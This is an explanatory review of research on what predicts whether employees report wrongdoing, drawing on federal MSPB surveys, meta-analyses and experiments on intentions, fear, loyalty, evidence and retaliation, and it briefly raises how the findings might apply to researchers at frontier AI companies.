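# What predicts whether employees report wrongdoing, and how far the findings apply to AI researchers

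## What counts as reporting wrongdoing, and how is it studied?

Whistleblowing occurs when a present or former member of an organization discloses wrongdoing in it to someone who may be able to act on it. An engineer who tells a regulator about a concealed defect is a whistleblower, and most researchers also use the word for a clerk who tells a manager about padded invoices. Many employees who see wrongdoing at work tell nobody. Organizational researchers have spent more than forty years trying to find out what separates those who report it from those who stay silent.

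The first efforts to study whistleblowing were collections of whistleblowers' stories, which Bjørkelo and Bye's *On the Appropriatness of Research Design* traces to writers in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. These collections leave out people who saw similar wrongdoing and kept quiet, so they cannot show why some people report and others don't. Surveys of whole workforces can show this because they include both groups. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 prompted the largest of these surveys. It protected federal employees who disclosed wrongdoing and set up the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), whose duties include studying whether such protections work.

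The question of who reports wrongdoing now also arises at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and whose researchers may see hazards that outsiders cannot. But most of the evidence comes from other kinds of workplace. How well it applies to AI researchers depends partly on what each study counted as a report and how it measured reporting.

### The definition and its edges

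Most later research follows the definition of whistleblowing that Near and Miceli proposed in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), when the field had little theory of its own. They defined it as "the disclosure by organization members (former or current) of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that their employers control, to people or organizations that may be able to do something about them. The whistleblower must also lack the authority to stop the practice, so a manager who ends it by giving an order is not a whistleblower.

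An employee who complains to a friend about a corrupt contract has not blown the whistle, because the friend can do nothing about the contract. A leak to a journalist counts if it discloses a practice that the leaker thinks is wrong, so a leak of next year's product plans would not, whoever receives it. Near and Miceli include anonymous sources, citing Deep Throat, the informant in the Watergate scandal.

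Resigning in public is harder to classify. Near and Miceli borrow Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice", which means speaking up to change something, and "exit", which means leaving. They class whistleblowing as voice. Someone who quits and says only that she has lost faith in the leadership has left without disclosing any wrongdoing. If her resignation letter describes a practice she believes is illegitimate, and it reaches people who could act, it counts as a report by a former member.

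Ordinary disagreement about risk is the hardest case to classify, and it is common wherever people work on hazardous technology. Near and Miceli exclude suggestions for improving things that the organization has a legitimate right to decide, where "legitimate" means that its members and society accept its authority to do them. A scientist who says in a meeting that a test should run two weeks longer is disagreeing with a decision, but she is reporting wrongdoing if she tells a director that she believes the company is skipping tests it promised a regulator. Near and Miceli also write that illegitimacy is in the eye of the beholder, so the distinction depends on what the employee believes, and two people could say the same words to the same director with only one of them reporting wrongdoing. What counts as legitimate also changes over time. Some firms once required their employees to buy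 the firm's products, and the practice lost its legitimacy when employees stopped accepting it.

Under the law as it stood in 2011, a person could be a whistleblower by researchers' definition but not by the courts'. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle*, published that year, cites a 2001 ruling in which a federal appeals court called disagreement with supervisors a normal part of most occupations. The same court held that an employee who confronts a wrongdoer about his own misconduct has not made a "disclosure", because she has revealed nothing hidden.

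Scholars in 1985 also disagreed about whether internal reports should count. Some counted only reports made outside the organization. Others also counted internal complaints made to someone other than the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included every kind of report because nobody had yet compared them, so nobody could know how they differed. They also included reports by auditors and others whose jobs require them to report wrongdoing, such as a Defense Department auditor who said he was transferred against his will after he reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts.

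### From seeing something to reporting it

Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing as a process, and separating its steps clears up most of the later confusion about what predicts it. An employee first has to see something or obtain evidence of it. She then has to judge it wrong, which is more likely when the evidence is unambiguous and the act conflicts with her own values or the organization's stated standards. Researchers call an employee who has reached this point an observer.

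Next she decides whether to act. Near and Miceli expected this to depend on how serious the matter is, whether she knows where to report it, and whether she thinks a report would get it corrected (researchers call this belief perceived efficacy). They also expected it to depend on what she stands to lose, whether she could find another job, and whether family or friends would support her. If she acts, she can report internally, to someone in the organization such as a supervisor or a compliance office, or externally, to a regulator, a legislator, the press or an advocacy group. Near and Miceli predicted that people would report externally when internal complaints had failed, when they feared the results of complaining internally or thought it less effective, or when they did not know the internal procedure.

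The organization then decides whether to halt the practice and whether to punish the person who reported it. Its response can start the cycle again. Someone whose complaint to an ombudsman produces no change may persist and go public, and someone whose employer punishes her may file a second report about the punishment. In 1985 nearly all of this was prediction, and Near and Miceli called the evidence behind it sparse.

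The steps matter because a predictor can affect one and not another. In a study of federal employees, *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (2019), Dungan, Young and Waytz found that, with other factors held equal, employees who said their agency had taught them how to report and what their rights were were no more likely to report than other employees. When they did report, however, they more often used internal channels. Whether training appears to matter therefore depends on whether a study measures the decision to report or the choice of channel.

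A change that raises the rate at one step can also lower it at another. Suppose that in an office of 100 people, 10 notice wrongdoing and 6 of them report it. After a training course, 20 notice and 10 report. The number of reports has risen from 6 to 10, but the reporting rate among observers has dropped from 60% to 50%, because the additional observers noticed smaller things or felt less sure of them. This problem affects any comparison of reporting rates across workplaces, and the published figures seldom allow a correction for it.

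### The federal surveys

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service. Much of the field's data on real reports comes from its questionnaires. It published results from the early rounds in *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) and from the 1992 round in *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993).

| Survey | Employees invited | Replies | Response rate | Said they had seen wrongdoing in the past year |
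|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 13,078 | 8,592 | 66% | 45% |
| 1983 | 7,563 | 4,897 | 65% | 23% |
| 1992 | 20,851 | 13,432 | 64% | 18% |
| 2010 | 71,970 | 42,020 | 58% | 11% |

The surveys all used random samples but covered different sets of agencies. The 1980 survey covered 15 departments and agencies. In 1983 the MSPB sampled the whole executive branch and drew extra people from the senior grades, so it limited direct comparisons between the two years to the 14 agencies that both surveys had covered. The 2010 survey went to 24 departments and agencies and again oversampled some groups, so the MSPB weighted the published percentages to correct for that. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) was an early statistical comparison of reporters with silent observers, using nearly 8,600 employees of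 15 organizations. Judging by the numbers, these were probably the 1980 respondents.

The key question, the same in 1992 and 2010, was whether the respondent had personally observed or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity involving the agency in the last 12 months. Respondents were told to answer no if they had only read about it or heard a rumor. Those who answered yes then described the most serious case, including what kind of activity it was, where it happened, what it cost, how often it occurred, and whom they had told. Those who had reported it also said whether others had identified them as the source and what happened next. In a separate block, all respondents, whether or not they had observed wrongdoing, said what would encourage them to report and how likely they would be to do so if the wrongdoer were, for example, their supervisor or a contractor.

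Survey respondents decided for themselves what counted as wrongdoing, and interpreted it broadly. One respondent in 1992 cited doctors who accepted regular meals from a drug company. Others cited the promotion of women and minorities under equal-opportunity rules, which is a complaint about a policy. Waste from a badly managed program was the most common answer in both years, at 35% and 39% of observers. Only about 5% in each year named a danger to public health or safety as the worst thing they had seen, so these surveys provide much more evidence about how people react to waste than to hazards.

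The surveys also miss people who resigned or lost their jobs over a report. Near and Miceli's definition includes former members, but the MSPB samples only current employees. The MSPB noticed this in 2010, when some respondents said that their agency had fired them in reprisal. To be in the sample, they must have won their jobs back or found new federal ones. The answers are also employees' perceptions. Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) quotes the MSPB's warning about its later survey data: "we cannot use it to state what actually happened."

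In 2019, Dungan and colleagues described the 2010 survey as the latest with direct questions about whistleblowing. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *2021 Merit Principles Survey* asked whether officials in the respondent's work unit had retaliated against an employee for a disclosure. The 2010 survey remains the one to use for counts of who reported wrongdoing and to whom.

### Who told whom in 2010

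In the raw 2010 data, 3,770 people said they had seen wrongdoing, and 93 of them did not say whom they had told. Dungan and colleagues sorted the other 3,677.

| What the observer did | Number | Share of 3,677 |
|---|---|---|
| Told nobody | 1,312 | 36% |
| Told only friends, family, co-workers or "other" | 601 | 16% |
| Reported through internal channels only | 1,405 | 38% |
| Reported both internally and externally | 272 | 7% |
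| Reported through external channels only | 87 | 2% |

The last three rows add up to 1,764 people who reported to someone able to act, or 48%. That figure depends on how the 601 are counted. Dungan and colleagues dropped them from their main analysis because it was unclear whether they had blown the whistle, and among the remaining 3,076 the reporting rate is 57%. If any conversation counted as a report, the rate would be 64%. In the 1992 data, half of observers had reported, or 62% if friends, family and co-workers count as recipients. Two accurate accounts of the same survey can therefore differ by 12 percentage points or more.

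Of the 1,764 reporters, 359 (about one in five) used an external channel, and 272 of those (three in four) had also reported internally. The other 87 reported only externally. Dungan and colleagues put everyone who used both routes in the external group, reasoning that this records where the report ended up. Respondents were asked to tick every recipient but not to give the order, so the counts are consistent with the familiar pattern of reporting internally first and then externally, but cannot confirm it.

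The "external" category also includes reports to union representatives, which were more common than reports to Congress or the news media. By the MSPB's weighted figures, 7.2% of observers had told a union representative, 1.8% had told a member of Congress or congressional staff, and 0.6% had told the news media. Reports to an agency's own Inspector General count as internal.

### Four ways to study it

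An intention study describes an imagined case and asks people what they would do. The researcher can randomly vary one detail, such as the seriousness of the harm, while keeping the rest of the case the same for everyone. This gives good evidence about what affects people's stated willingness to report, but people tend to overstate what they would do. Dungan and colleagues, citing earlier reviews, add that the factors that predict intentions do not always predict real reports. The MSPB survey includes questions about hypothetical wrongdoers, so it provides evidence on both intentions and real reports.

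Surveys of people who observed wrongdoing ask about real events in which respondents had careers at stake, and no other design gets as close to actual reporting decisions on such a scale. This design has several weaknesses. Each respondent saw a different wrong, and memory fades. People may also describe their motives so as to justify what they did. Dungan and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own analysis, since the respondents knew what the survey was about and were looking back on a choice they had already made. Cause and effect can also be confused. Near and Miceli expected whistleblowers to start out loyal and to lose that loyalty if the organization ignored or punished them. A survey taken afterwards would then show whistleblowers to be less loyal than other employees, which could be misread as evidence that disloyal people are more likely to report.

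Laboratory studies of behavior avoid the problem of recall by staging wrongdoing and observing who reports it. Researchers assign the conditions at random, so they can attribute differences between groups to the conditions. In one experiment that Dungan and colleagues cite, only 9.4% of people reported when they had the opportunity. But participants' livelihoods don't depend on the outcome, they have no long friendship with the wrongdoer, and they may never see the experimenter again, so their reasons for staying silent or speaking up differ from those of employees.

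A natural experiment uses a change that affected some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If one state begins to pay rewards for tips and a similar state does not, the difference in how their reports change is evidence of the rewards' effect. This evidence comes from decisions with real stakes and doesn't rely on what people say about themselves. The design fails if reporting in the two states would have diverged without the rewards. It also tends to rely on official records, which omit observers who stayed silent, so a rise in reports may just reflect a rise in wrongdoing.

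The share of observers who reported wrongdoing rose from 30% in the 1983 survey to 50% in the 1992 survey. Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Act in 1989, and it may have helped. But this is a before-and-after comparison, not a natural experiment, because the Act covered the whole surveyed workforce and left no unaffected group for comparison. Postal workers, who were outside the relevant personnel law, might have served as one, but the MSPB left them out of its sample. The MSPB also credited agency programs that encouraged employees to identify problems. The share of employees who saw any wrongdoing fell between the surveys, so the 1992 observers may have seen different kinds of wrongdoing from those in 1983.

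### Reading a correlation and an odds ratio

Most results in this field come as one of two numbers. One is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things move together. A correlation of 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and 1 means they rise together in a perfectly straight line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with the other, so a correlation of 0.2, which is respectable in research on behavior, leaves 96% unexplained. A correlation does not show which came first or whether some third thing drives both.

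An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of reporting change when a predictor rises by one unit, and 1 means no change. The odds are the number who report divided by the number who do not. In the 2010 data, with the 601 left out, that is 1,764 divided by 1,312, or about 1.34. Dungan and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.32 for concern for others, measured on a five-point scale. Starting from average odds, a one-point rise multiplies 1.34 by 1.32 to give about 1.77, which raises the chance of reporting from 57% to 64%. A two-point rise multiplies the odds by 1.32 twice and raises the chance to about 70%. Concern about loyalty had an odds ratio of 0.88, so a one-unit rise lowers the chance from 57% to 54%.

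The odds ratio of 1.32 means that the odds of reporting rose by 32%, but it is often misread as "32% more likely to report". The chance of reporting rose by seven percentage points, or about an eighth of its starting value. Each estimate also has a margin of error. For loyalty, the 95% interval ran from 0.76 to 1.00, the value at which loyalty would make no difference.

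## Do people do what they say they would, and which factors predict real reports?

People say they would report wrongdoing more often than they actually do. As evidence, Dungan and colleagues cite *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012), an experiment that gave 149 laboratory participants a real choice between complying with an experimenter's unethical request, refusing, and reporting the experimenter to a higher authority. About 77% complied, 14% refused and 9.4% (14 people) reported the experimenter.

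Refusing and reporting turned out to be different decisions. Roughly 35 people refused the experimenter's request, but about 21 of them did not report it. Their refusal ended their own part in the misconduct but did not stop the experimenter from asking the next person. The researchers found no significant differences in personal characteristics that would explain who complied, refused or reported, but with only 14 reporters, the study could have detected only a large difference.

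The experiment's 9.4% reporting rate is better evidence that few people defy an authority than of how often employees report wrongdoing. Among federal employees in the 2010 survey who had either reported the wrongdoing they saw or told nobody, 57% had reported it. Most federal observers had seen waste and had up to a year to tell a supervisor, whereas participants in the experiment had to act against the person giving them instructions.

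### What the pooled studies found

*Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in all, to estimate the average strength of each relationship. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with people's intention to report than with whether they had reported. Studies of intention alone therefore tend to overestimate how well these characteristics predict actual reporting.

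Some factors also related differently to intentions and to actual reporting. According to Bjørkelo and Bye, who re-examined the meta-analysis, job satisfaction was unrelated to intentions (a correlation of −0.01) but modestly related to actual reporting (0.19). The threat of retaliation was associated with weaker intentions but had no clear relation to actual reporting. Higher job level and a workplace climate that favored reporting were associated with both stronger intentions and more actual reporting.

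Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found only two studies that measured both intentions and reporting. The average correlation between intentions and reporting was 0.05, close to zero. Taken at face value, this would make most of the field's research useless for predicting who reports. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of the factors behind people's intentions. Of these, 117 gave people an imagined case, 70 asked for their general views, and only 30 dealt with past events.

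But a correlation of 0.05 is weak evidence that intentions don't matter. In one of the two studies, researchers asked fast-food restaurant employees whether they would report a co-worker who took or gave away french fries, and at the same time asked whether they had reported such a theft in the past year. The correlation was 0.18, so the other study must have found one below 0.05. Because the researchers compared intentions with past reporting, they didn't test whether intentions predict later reporting. An employee who had suffered for reporting a co-worker might have decided never to do it again, and her answers would then lower the correlation. Bjørkelo and Bye cite a study of bank employees in which those who had blown the whistle before were somewhat less willing to do so in an imagined case (a correlation of −0.20).

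They think timing may explain some of the other differences too, because scenario studies usually measure attitudes before people decide what they would do, and surveys of real observers measure them afterwards. The correlation of 0.19 between job satisfaction and reporting may mean that satisfied employees report more, or that employees whose reports went well became more satisfied, while those whose reports went badly left before the survey.

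The same doubt applies to fear of retaliation. In a 1984 study by Miceli and Near, federal employees who had reported wrongdoing externally thought retaliation most likely, followed by those who saw wrongdoing but didn't report it, those who reported it internally, and those who saw none. The external reporters may have expected retaliation before they reported, or come to expect it because of what happened to them afterwards. When Bjørkelo and Bye wrote, they knew of no published field study that had measured attitudes first and then recorded who reported.

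An average can also hide two opposite effects. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran were surprised to find that people were more willing to report wrongdoers they were close to. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) looked into this by pooling 22 experiments on intentions to report, with 4,316 participants. Being a friend of the wrongdoer, or feeling connected in some other way, lowered average willingness to report by 0.46 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). Being close in rank raised it by 0.34. Combining both kinds of closeness gave an effect of −0.21, on the edge of statistical significance. People were therefore most willing to report someone at their own level who was not a friend. Since the experiments measured only intentions, this finding still needs to be tested on real reports.

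### Real and imagined cases in one survey

In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) tried to compare intentions and behavior more directly. In a 2017 survey, Oelrich asked 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, in their current company. Nearly one in five had, and they said whether they had reported it. The others imagined discovering such a crime and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to report it. Both groups then answered matching questions about their fears.

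Oelrich expected a gap between intentions and actual reports because of Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, a standard model in psychology. In this model, people form an intention based on their attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel and the control they think they have over it. They then act on the intention if they have judged their control correctly. For example, a nurse might intend to report a drug theft because she believes the hotline is anonymous. If she then learns that it requires her name, she has less control over the consequences than she thought and may stay silent. Studies of whistleblowing have mostly tested what shapes intentions, not whether people act on them. According to Bjørkelo and Bye, South Korean police officers' intention to report internally correlated at 0.42 with social pressure and at 0.28 with perceived control, but the researchers did not measure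 actual reports.

In Oelrich's survey, about 42% of the 233 people with a usable answer about a real case had reported it. The 935 people with an imagined case averaged 3.35, a little above "undecided". To compare the groups, Oelrich scored a real report as 5 and silence as 1, for a mean of 2.70. The lower mean for real cases fits the view that people overstate what they would do, but the comparison is crude because nobody with a real case could answer "undecided".

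Fear seemed to matter more in real cases. Each one-point increase in fear, on a five-point scale, lowered the reporting score by 0.32 in real cases and by 0.08 in imagined ones. Real cases could only score 1 (silence) or 5 (a report), so a drop of 0.32 means the chance of reporting fell by about 8 percentage points. This scoring also accounts for part of the fourfold difference, because it made the scores in real cases more spread out (a standard deviation of 1.98, compared with 1.14). If fear varied equally in both groups, adjusting for the difference in spread leaves its effect a little over twice as large in real cases.

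Oelrich also ran models that treated answers as yes or no. When "rather likely" counted as a yes and "rather unlikely" as a no, fear again had a significantly larger effect in real cases than in hypothetical ones. When only "very likely" and "very unlikely" counted, the two effects were nearly the same (coefficients of −0.40 and −0.35). The evidence that people underestimate how much fear affects them therefore depends partly on how lukewarm answers are interpreted.

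Oelrich's "fear of retaliation" score also covers more than punishment. It combines three questions: whether people feared negative consequences at work, whether they feared the case would not be thoroughly investigated, and whether they doubted that their identity would stay confidential. The second question is closer to perceived efficacy, so an employee who expected no punishment but thought the company would suppress the case could still score fairly high.

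Compliance measures, such as a code of conduct, training and a compliance officer, were associated with more reporting in both groups. Whether the association was stronger in real cases depended on the statistical model. Gender, rank and length of service had no clear effect in either group. The estimates for age were similar for intentions and behavior (0.10 and 0.07 per age band), but the estimate for behavior was much less certain because there were far fewer real cases. Oelrich concludes that age predicted intentions but not behavior, but these figures don't show that its effect differed between the two.

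Different people answered about real and imagined cases, which is another weakness of the survey. Oelrich reports that the groups did not differ significantly in characteristics such as gender, age and position, although the paper's correlation table shows somewhat more women among those with imagined cases. People who have come across fraud may also work in different kinds of company from those who have not.

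### Fourteen factors among federal employees

Dungan and colleagues avoided this problem because the observers in the 2010 federal survey answered questions about both imagined wrongdoers and a real case. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, on 147 survey questions. They found 14 groups, or factors, in the answers of the 34,463 employees who had seen no wrongdoing, and the same grouping fitted the observers' answers acceptably.

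Next they ran two regressions on the observers. A regression estimates how each factor relates to an outcome while holding the others constant. The first outcome was how likely people said they were to report six imagined wrongdoers, ranging from a co-worker to a political appointee. The second was whether they had reported the real wrongdoing or told nobody. In the table, a dagger (†) marks statistically significant results. The figures for intentions show how many standard deviations the intention to report changes when a factor rises by one standard deviation. The figures for real reports are odds ratios for a one-point rise in the factor.

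| Factor | What the questions covered | Intention to report | Real report (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Public service, standing up for others' rights | 0.12† | 1.32† |
| Loyalty | Harm to colleagues, the agency or one's standing with them | −0.19† | 0.88† |
| Fear of reprisal | Loss of promotion, awards, training or favors | −0.07† | 1.00 |
| Importance of protections | Need for confidentiality and protection from reprisal | −0.03 | 0.85† |
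| Doubts about the act | Whether it was serious enough and there was enough proof | 0.01 | 0.83† |
| Understanding of agencies | What bodies such as the inspector general do with reports | 0.06† | 1.16† |
| Whistleblowing education | Whether the agency had explained rights and anonymous reporting | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Organizational fairness | Fair treatment and hiring | −0.02 | 1.13† |
| Organizational efficiency | Good use of staff, dealing with poor performers | 0.02 | 0.92 |
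| Job recognition | Reward for good work | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Job satisfaction | Motivation, resources, worthwhile work | −0.01 | 1.07 |
| Leadership satisfaction | Feedback and satisfaction with managers | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Job barriers | Colleagues, managers or rules that hold back one's work | 0.02 | 1.11† |
| Job benefits | Importance of bonuses, advancement and perks | 0.08† | 1.05 |

Concern for others had the largest effect on real reports, with a one-point rise taking the reporting rate from 57% to about 64%. The scales differed in length, so the odds ratios give only an approximate ranking, but no other factor had an odds ratio close to this one. Loyalty had the largest effect on intentions and a smaller one on real reports. In a footnote, Dungan and colleagues call the association with job barriers non-significant, but their table gives a p-value of 0.019, which would normally count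 as significant.

Fear of reprisal predicted intentions but not real reports, the opposite of what Oelrich's results suggest. There are several reasons to be careful about concluding that fear of punishment makes people say they would stay silent but doesn't keep them silent in practice.

Fear and loyalty were strongly correlated (0.67). Some of the "loyalty" questions asked whether people worried about damaging relationships with co-workers or seeming disloyal. Someone who expects colleagues to shun her would score high on these, and shunning is a form of retaliation. Because the regression compares people with the same loyalty score, it may attribute some of fear's effect to loyalty. The importance of protections, which did predict silence, also partly reflects fear, since people who say they would need confidentiality and protection from reprisal before reporting presumably think they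 could be harmed. The seven questions in the fear factor covered things like promotions, appraisals and training, plus retaliation "in another way", but none specifically mentioned dismissal.

Survey respondents said what would influence them if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow, not what they had feared when they decided whether to report. Suppose an employee reported a contractor's overcharging without much worry and then lost her promotion. If surveyed afterwards, she would say that she feared losing promotions, and she would appear in the data as a frightened person who reported. If enough people who reported had this experience, fear would seem to make no difference to reporting, even if it had kept many others silent.

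### How well do the results hold up?

The same timing problem affects most of the other factors. Employees who understand what an inspector general does may be more likely to report, but employees may also learn this by reporting. One of the questions used to measure concern for others was whether people would "go to bat for the rights of others" even if it meant ridicule, and an employee who had just reported her manager would have good reason to say yes.

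The sample has no dismissed employees, which could also distort the results, though it is hard to guess in which direction. If those employees were unusually willing to sacrifice themselves for others, the survey underestimates the importance of that trait. If they were unusually unafraid, it misses some of the evidence that fear keeps others silent.

Dungan and colleagues reran the analysis with the frequency and cost of the wrongdoing included. Concern for others remained a clear predictor, but loyalty was no longer significant at the usual threshold. They suggest that when wrongdoing happens often enough, it may overwhelm people's loyalty. However, the odds ratio for loyalty moved only from 0.88 to 0.89, and its p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.09. The estimate was already uncertain, so a slight change was enough to make it non-significant.

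A second study addressed the concern that people had adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. Dungan and colleagues recruited 150 workers online, who answered one question about each of the 14 factors before learning that they would be asked whether they'd report an imagined wrongdoer. (One question was about their rights if they disclosed wrongdoing, so they may have had some idea of the topic.) Only concern for others and loyalty predicted whether they said they would report. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because people were justifying their past behavior. But the study again measured intentions, and 150 people were too few to reliably detect small effects for the other 12 factors.

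The same participants also rated how much each factor would matter to someone at their organization. They rated protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and organizational fairness highest. Concern for others ranked ninth and loyalty eleventh. Dungan and colleagues conclude that people underestimate moral motives. They may be right, but their conclusion assumes that the regressions correctly separated moral motives from fear, which is uncertain because fear and loyalty overlap.

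The federal survey asked whether people thought a report would change anything, but none of the 14 factors includes those questions. The comparison could therefore be missing a strong predictor, and some of the factors in the table may be proxies for it. For example, employees who think their organization is fair may report more because they expect it to act on their reports.

### Proof and seriousness

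Doubts about the wrongdoing had the second-largest effect on real reports. This factor combined worries that the evidence was insufficient, that the matter was not serious enough, and that it might not count as fraud, waste or unlawful behavior. A one-point rise in doubt lowers the chance of reporting from 57% to about 53%, and a two-point rise to about 48%.

Doubt had no effect on intentions, and the difference probably comes from how researchers write imagined cases. They typically ask what you would do if the wrongdoer were your supervisor, which tells you there is a wrongdoer. Real observers often have to work this out for themselves. An analyst who notices two invoices with the same number may have found fraud or a typing error, and her willingness to report fraud does little to predict what she'll do before she knows which it is. Intention studies therefore probably underestimate the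 effect of uncertain evidence.

Other research on real wrongdoing also suggests that having evidence matters. According to a digest in The Psychologist of a 2012 study by Miceli, Near, Rehg and Van Scotter, observers of wrongdoing weigh the benefits of reporting, which they think are more likely if they have evidence and some leverage over the organization. The researchers suggested that employers teach staff what counts as sufficient evidence. That wouldn't help an employee who knows what proof she needs but has no access to the documents that contain it.

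The effect of seriousness is harder to assess. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) lists seriousness among the situational factors that raise reporting rates, along with financial incentives and a climate that approves of whistleblowing. In the federal data, the result depends on how seriousness is measured. Employees were more likely to report wrongdoing that happened more often, with an odds ratio of 1.30 for each step from "once or rarely" to "occasionally" to "frequently", but the amount of money involved made no clear difference.

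One reason may be that people who saw only minor wrongdoing didn't count it when they answered the survey. The survey asked about "illegal or wasteful" activity, and an employee who thought a small overcharge was trivial might have answered that she had seen nothing. Comparing only the remaining cases would make seriousness look less important than it is. Frequent wrongdoing gives people more chances to collect proof and makes an innocent explanation less likely, so frequency may affect reporting partly because the evidence is stronger.

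### Which predictors are consistent?

Demographic characteristics are among the least consistent predictors. Of the 12 studies of gender that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, five found women more willing to report and seven found men more willing. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that women were more likely to have actually reported, while Oelrich found no difference. Results for rank also conflict. In Nicholls and colleagues' review, one study found stronger intentions to report among senior people and four found them among lower-level employees.

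Personality has some support as a predictor of reporting. Bjørkelo and Bye cite evidence that people who report are more extroverted and dominant than colleagues who stay silent. Reporting is unlikely to have caused these traits, because they are fairly stable in adults. Bjørkelo and Bye also describe a 2012 study by Miceli and colleagues, in which people with a more proactive personality were more likely to have reported (an odds ratio of 1.43). The odds ratio was larger, at 2.34, for how much leverage people thought they had in the situation.

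Evidence on whether moral values predict reporting is mixed. Nicholls and colleagues found that six of seven studies linked what they call moral intensity (the strength of a person's morals) to stronger intentions to report, and the seventh partly supported the link. But Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment on actual reporting in which people who scored higher on moral reasoning were less likely to report. Reporting may depend on how much people care what happens to others rather than on how well they reason about a dilemma in a test.

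According to Dungan and colleagues, a 2009 review by Vadera, Aguilera and Caza found that personal moral values were inconsistently associated with whistleblowing, while features of the organization and the situation consistently affected people's willingness to report. These features included support for whistleblowers, education about reporting channels, protection of identity, sufficient proof and fear of retaliation. The same contrast recurs throughout this literature.

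The federal results only partly fit this contrast. Concern for others, a personal value, was the strongest predictor of real reports, while education about reporting did not affect whether people reported. Of the items on the list, the federal data most directly support sufficient proof. Employees who doubted their evidence were less likely to have reported, though the same doubts had no effect on what they said they would do.

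## How often are reporters punished, and does fear of it keep others silent?

Among people who report wrongdoing at work, the share who say they suffered retaliation ranges from about 8% in a survey of internal auditors, whose employers pay them to look for problems, to 92% in a survey of top managers at American companies in 2020. To estimate what would happen if she reported her supervisor, an ordinary employee would also need to know whom the researchers counted, what they counted as retaliation, and how many people the survey missed because they had already lost their jobs.

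### Several rates from one survey

In 2010, 42.5% of federal employees who had reported wrongdoing told the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) that others had identified them as the source, down from 53.1% in 1992. The MSPB asked those who had been identified what had happened to them, and they could choose more than one answer.

| What identified reporters said | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened to me | 37.2% | 44.0% |
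| Management gave me credit | 9.2% | 7.1% |
| My co-workers were unhappy with me | 18.4% | 17.6% |
| My supervisor was unhappy with me | 31.2% | 28.6% |
| Someone above my supervisor was unhappy with me | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| I received a threat of reprisal | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| I received an actual reprisal | 18.7% | 21.6% |

About one in five identified reporters in 2010 said they had suffered an actual reprisal. A separate question asked whether management had retaliated or threatened to retaliate in the past 12 months, and 36.2% said yes, almost the same as the 36.9% in 1992. A journalist could cite the same survey to say that a fifth of identified whistleblowers suffer reprisals or that more than a third suffer reprisals or threats.

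The rates are much lower for reporters as a whole, because most said that nobody had identified them. Assuming that nobody retaliated against the unidentified reporters, about 15 of every 100 reporters in 2010 faced a reprisal or a threat, and about 9 faced an actual reprisal. On the same assumption, the 1992 figures were about 20 and 10. An identified reporter's risk hardly changed over those 18 years, but the average reporter's risk of a reprisal or threat fell by about a fifth because more reporters stayed unidentified.

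These estimates also depend on who counts as a reporter. The MSPB says that about 400 people described a reprisal or a threat. If they were 36.2% of the identified reporters, there were about 1,100 identified reporters and roughly 2,600 reporters altogether. But only 1,764 people in the survey had told someone able to act, so the 2,600 probably include many who had told only friends, family or co-workers, which managers have little reason to punish. Dividing 400 by 2,600 gives 15%, and dividing it by 1,764 gives 23%. For federal employees who told someone able to act, the risk of a reprisal or a threat was probably between those two figures.

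That range leaves out anything that happened after the survey, such as a poor appraisal the following spring, and most people who had already left. Suppose that 10 out of 100 identified reporters lose their jobs over their reports, and that 19 of the other 90 suffer some lesser reprisal. A survey of current employees would give a reprisal rate of 21%, but the true rate would be 29%. Nobody knows how many federal employees lost their jobs over their reports.

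Other figures have different denominators. In the MSPB's 2016 survey, 6.2% of all employees said they had observed or experienced retaliation against a whistleblower, according to Federal News Network's *Employees tell MSPB they've seen or experienced more discrimination, whistleblower retaliation*. Most employees have no wrongdoing to report in a given year, so 6.2% of a whole workforce could mean a high rate among those who do report.

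The 8% figure comes from *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, a news summary of a survey by Marcia Miceli and colleagues of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. Auditors who report embezzlement are doing their job, and their managers expect to hear bad news from them. The low rate suggests that retaliation is less common when reporting is part of the job, though auditors may also document their cases better than other employees do.

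### What counts as retaliation

The roughly 400 federal employees who described a reprisal or a threat in 2010 also said what form it took. The table lists the forms they said they had actually experienced.

| Form of reprisal | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning by co-workers or managers | 48.8% | 63.5% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 47.6% | 54.3% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 48.2% | 50.3% |
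| Denial of an award | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| Denial of training | 19.0% | 39.8% |
| Denial of promotion | 18.5% | 38.9% |
| Transfer to a job with less desirable duties | 22.9% | 29.1% |
| Demotion | 3.1% | 14.8% |
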